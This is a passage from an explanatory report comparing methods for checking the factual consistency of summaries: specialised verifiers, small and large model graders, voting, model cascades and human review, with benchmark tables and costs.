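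Simply asking a model to reason step by step is less reliable. On *LongNovel*, this lowered Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 57% to 54% on sources of 16,000 tokens, from 61% to 57% at 32,000 and from 48% to 45% at 100,000, but raised it from 53% to 58% at 64,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with such a prompt at three of the four lengths, while DeepSeek-V3 did worse at all of them.

### How specialised verifiers work

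Early specialised verifiers treated consistency checking as an entailment problem. As Agarwal (2024) explains in *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains*, an entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For a consistency check, the source is the first text and the summary is the second. These models handle long sources badly because the datasets used to train them consist mostly of single sentences.

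SummaC, a verifier from 2022, works around this by comparing every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the source. In its simplest version, each summary sentence keeps its highest entailment score, and the summary gets the average:

score = average over summary sentences of (highest score over source sentences)

This creates two problems. If a statement combines facts from two source sentences, neither sentence alone implies it. The average can also hide a bad sentence among several good ones.

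AlignScore (2023) compares the summary with longer pieces of the source, about 350 tokens each. It has only 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and fact checking.

MiniCheck (2024) needs far fewer training examples because its developers designed them for this task. In one method, GPT-3.5 splits a statement into single facts, and GPT-4 writes pairs of sentences that support a fact only when read together. A document containing both sentences supports the statement. Removing one of the two sentences produces a very similar document that no longer supports the statement. A model trained on both versions has to learn to combine evidence, because counting shared words isn't enough. MiniCheck comes in several sizes, including 0.8 billion and 7 billion parameters.

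FaithLens (2025) also gives reasons for its verdicts. Si and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2, keeping only those that came with the correct verdict and passed further quality checks. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a Llama 3.1 8B without this training to the correct verdict.

Training raised FaithLens's average macro F1 across 12 datasets from 56.3 to 86.4, slightly above GPT-5.2's 86.1. Checking 1,200 texts cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. People compared explanations from FaithLens and GPT-4o on 120 texts, and found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and GPT-4o's in 12%. Neither the training reward nor this comparison directly tests whether an explanation is true.

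### Where small models stand in 2026

The main shared test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of statements that people have checked against a source. Four contain only summaries: two of news, one of interviews and one of council meetings. A fifth, RAGTruth, mixes news summaries with other kinds of text. Of the two news sets, the one from CNN and the Daily Mail has whole summaries of about three sentences, and XSum has one-sentence summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and IBM's Granite Guardian come from *HalluGuard* (2025), and those for the small MiniCheck model come from *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026). The figures for the two Nimble models come from Hobbs and Hinson, who read them from the public leaderboard in November 2026.

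| Grader | Parameters | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | Interviews | Council meetings | All 11 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted (2024) | 8 billion | 54.7 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 75.5 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted (2024) | undisclosed | 68.1 | 76.8 | 71.4 | 79.8 | 75.9 |
| MiniCheck-Flan-T5-L (2024) | 0.8 billion | 69.9 | 74.3 | – | – | – |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (2025) | 8 billion | 67.0 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 78.6 | 76.5 |
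| nimble-v4 (2026) | 9 billion | 67.8 | 78.5 | 72.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| nimble-v4-max (2026) | 27 billion | 67.6 | 78.6 | 73.3 | 82.4 | 79.5 |

Llama 2-Chat 7B scored 50.4% on an older and larger collection that includes the same two kinds of news summary. On single-sentence summaries, prompted small models have since closed most of the gap with GPT-4o, and trained ones have surpassed it. The 9-billion-parameter model's average is less than two points below the best published one. On the longer CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Llama 3.1 8B was still close to chance, and the best models in the table scored below 70%. That set has only 57 faulty summaries, so small differences in that column mean little.

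Progress among the trained models has been slow. A MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters had already reached about 77% by early 2025. Faulty labels may be part of the reason. Another team judged 9.1% of the original test examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled, after which Si and colleagues used a cleaned version. FaithLens's score of 86.4 comes from this version, with one more dataset and a different measure, so it does not show that FaithLens is better than the Nimble models. The labels are public, so any of these models may have been trained on them.

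Nimble belongs to a new group of products called decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. These models can still be lenient. Hobbs and Hinson tested two unnamed commercial decision models on all 29,320 statements. Averaged over the 11 datasets, the two models passed about 89% of supported statements and 34% of unsupported ones. They passed 63% and 67% of the faulty CNN/Daily Mail summaries.

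The smallest general chat models are still much more lenient. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B, a 2024 model, accepted 91% to 97% of the texts from LLM-AggreFact and SummEdits. Only 37% of the summaries in SummEdits are consistent. If the sample had the same mix, accepting 91% of it would mean accepting at least 86% of the inconsistent summaries, since (91 − 37) ÷ 63 is about 0.86.

Long sources are the other weak point. The table gives balanced accuracy on *LongNovel*, where each test set is half consistent and half faulty. The researchers counted unusable replies as wrong, which is why some scores are far below 50%.

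| Grader | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 50% | 39% | 42% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 61% | 53% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on similar summaries | 77% | 77% | 80% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79% | 77% | 81% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79% | 81% | 83% | 83% |

On long texts, Llama 3.1 8B repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of judging the one it was given. After training on 5,354 examples, Qwen3-8B matched GPT-5.2, even on sources two to three times longer than any in the training set. However, the researchers produced the training and test summaries by the same methods, which gives the trained model an advantage it would not have on other documents. Training also improved Llama 3.1 8B at every length, but it still scored only 21% at 64,000 tokens, compared with 72% on the shortest sources.

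In 2026, a team can get good results from a small open model if its sources are short and it uses a trained verifier, or if it can train a model on documents like its own. Chat models of the same size have improved since Llama 2-Chat 7B, but those not trained to check summaries may still do little better than chance on whole summaries.

### What specialised verifiers get wrong

Two verifiers with nearly the same score can reject quite different texts. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared three MiniCheck models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo on LLM-AggreFact, which they divided into 14 datasets. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck averaged 77.4% balanced accuracy and GPT-4 Turbo 76.2%. To measure their agreement, Godbole and Jia divided the number of texts both models rejected by the number at least one rejected. The result was below 50% on five of the datasets and below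 65% on nine. A developer studying the errors these models found would therefore see different errors depending on which model they used.

All five models relied heavily on how many words a statement shared with its source. They tended to reject supported statements that paraphrased the source, and to accept unsupported ones that copied most of its words. In summaries and long answers with the most copying, they caught only about half of the unsupported statements. A summariser that rewrites its source well could therefore score worse than one that copies long passages and changes a number.

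Verifiers that read the source in pieces usually accept a statement if at least one piece supports it, so they can also miss support that is spread over several pieces. Godbole and Jia tested this by making the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck read long sources in pieces of about 500 tokens. When no single piece contained all the wording that the statement shared with the source, the verdict changed from supported to unsupported in more than 10% of cases on eight of 11 datasets. The opposite change always stayed below 5%.

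These errors can distort the scores of whole systems. On the interview summaries, all five models had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the summarisers' share of unsupported sentences by about 12 percentage points, and one of the smaller MiniCheck models overestimated it by 11. For whole summaries, the errors grew to 18 and 21 points.

Rankings were more reliable. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck misjudged about 20% of system pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo 26%. In those pairs, they either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that the labels showed. None of the five models ranked a significantly worse system above a better one.

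Nearly all checkers do poorly on the hardest summaries. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 660 summaries by ten language models, mostly ones on which five popular checkers had disagreed. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 58% balanced accuracy, and three MiniCheck models scored 51% to 55%. The selection guaranteed low scores for the five original checkers, but neither GPT-4 Turbo nor MiniCheck was among them. If a team uses one checker's uncertain scores to find difficult summaries, a second checker is unlikely to classify them reliably.

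### Several graders voting

A majority vote improves accuracy if the graders make different mistakes. When three independent graders are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they all fail on the same summaries, the vote is no more accurate than a single grader.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how far graders share their errors. They assume that each item has its own probability q of a correct verdict, and that the average of q is the grader's accuracy p. The error correlation is

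ρ = variance of q ÷ [p × (1 − p)]

If ρ is 0, the grader is equally likely to be right on every item. If ρ is 1, it is always right on some items and always wrong on the others, so asking again cannot help. The table applies their model to a grader that is right 70% of the time.

| Error correlation ρ | One vote | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.3 | 70.0% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
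| 0.7 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The measured correlations were close to the bottom of this table. In a test of choosing the better of two answers, they were 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated votes by Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five votes by Qwen3-1.7B were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for one vote. The model in the table predicted the accuracy of such juries to within 2 percentage points, while assuming independence typically gave an error of 8 or 9 points.

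Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. The same happened when Jain and colleagues combined 14 graders, all of which missed 26% of the faulty feedback. On long novel summaries, a vote between DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone on the two longest sets, though it required three times as many verdicts.

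More elaborate combinations do somewhat better. Hobbs and Hinson cite RAIM, a panel of ten open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters each. It weights the models' verdicts using a regression fitted to labelled examples. On eight tests, its balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points lower than a leading large model's, and it cost about 1/64 as much.

GauntletScore reached 79.5% on LLM-AggreFact, about two points above either of its two decision models alone. The mix of errors changed more than the total. The share of unsupported statements it accepted fell from about 34% to 23%, but the share of supported statements it accepted also fell, from about 89% to 82%. Much of the result comes from the system's third member, a large general model. On a sample of 2,992 statements, that model scored 79.6% alone and the whole system scored 80.0%, a difference that could easily be chance.

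One part of the system was a program that compared the numbers in a statement with those in the source, looking for errors like the five cracked supports in the Harwick summary. It caught only 29 unsupported statements and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. These were each about 0.5% of their kind, so the program added almost nothing to J across the whole test.

### A larger model or a person for doubtful cases

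A cheap grader can handle most summaries and pass the rest to a more expensive one. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested this on 495 statements from LLM-AggreFact, using Jev, a commercial decision model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The combined system kept Jev's verdict when Jev was confident and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra's.

| Grader | Balanced accuracy | False acceptance rate | Cost per 1,000 statements |
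|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Jev, then GPT-6 Astra if in doubt | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

The three accuracies are too close to separate with 495 statements. The false acceptance rates differ much more, with Jev accepting nearly two thirds more unsupported statements than GPT-6 Astra. The combination cost a third as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, but it kept many of Jev's wrong acceptances because Jev's confidence in them was high.

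Choosing statements at random for the second check worked as well as choosing those on which Jev was unsure, so Jev's confidence was of little use for finding its mistakes, at least in a test of this size. A team that mainly fears false acceptances could instead send the larger model everything the cheap grader passes, and accept a summary only if both models approve it. This can only lower the false acceptance rate, but it costs more when most summaries pass, and it rejects more good summaries.

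Confident agreement between two graders is a better reason to skip the second check. In GauntletScore, both decision models were highly confident that 5,911 of the 29,320 statements had support, and 98.7% of those did, compared with 78% of all statements in the test. This rule settled only a fifth of the cases, so the larger model still had to read the rest.

People can take the place of the larger model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, and a verifier passes 89% of the consistent ones and 33% of the faulty ones, roughly the averages for the two decision models. It rejects 99 good summaries and 67 faulty ones. If people check these 166 and remove the faulty ones, 33 of the 834 summaries that nobody checked are still faulty, or about 4%. If a grader with a J of 0 rejected the same number, 10% of the unchecked summaries would be faulty.

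One of the decision models achieved rates of 97% and 63% on whole news summaries. At those rates, people would have about 60 summaries to check, but nearly 7% of the others would be faulty. Reviewing only the rejected summaries is therefore not enough when errors have serious consequences.

Human reviewers miss errors too, and a model can help them. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a language model propose as many possible errors as it could, then decided themselves which were real. This raised the number of known errors in their collection by 31% and exposed errors in 128 of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent. Bao and colleagues found that even specialists sometimes agreed no better than chance when they worked alone, but agreed much more after discussing their differences. For the most important summaries, two people should check the text independently and then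 discuss their differences, with a model's list of possible errors as an aid.

| Option | Suitable use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt to a small chat model | Trying out a checking procedure before choosing a grader | May be close to chance on whole summaries |
| List of errors from a large model | Helping an editor find and correct mistakes | Misses some errors and flags harmless omissions |
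| Sentence-by-sentence check | Summaries of several sentences, with a grader that rarely rejects good sentences | Rejects too many good summaries if the grader is weak |
| Small model with thinking | Choosing the better of two texts | Little evidence on summaries |
| Specialised verifier with up to 9 billion parameters | Large volumes of short texts, or data that must stay on the premises | Penalises paraphrase and passes many near-copies with one error |
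| Small model trained on the team's own documents | Long or unusual sources | Needs thousands of examples and may not work on other material |
| Several different graders | Lowering false acceptances by requiring more than one approval | Shared errors remain, and more good summaries fail |
| Cheap verifier followed by a larger model | Cutting the cost of a large model | The cheap verifier's confident mistakes get through |
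| Human review | Summaries where one error could do serious harm, and labels for audits | Slow and costly, and one reviewer working alone misses errors |
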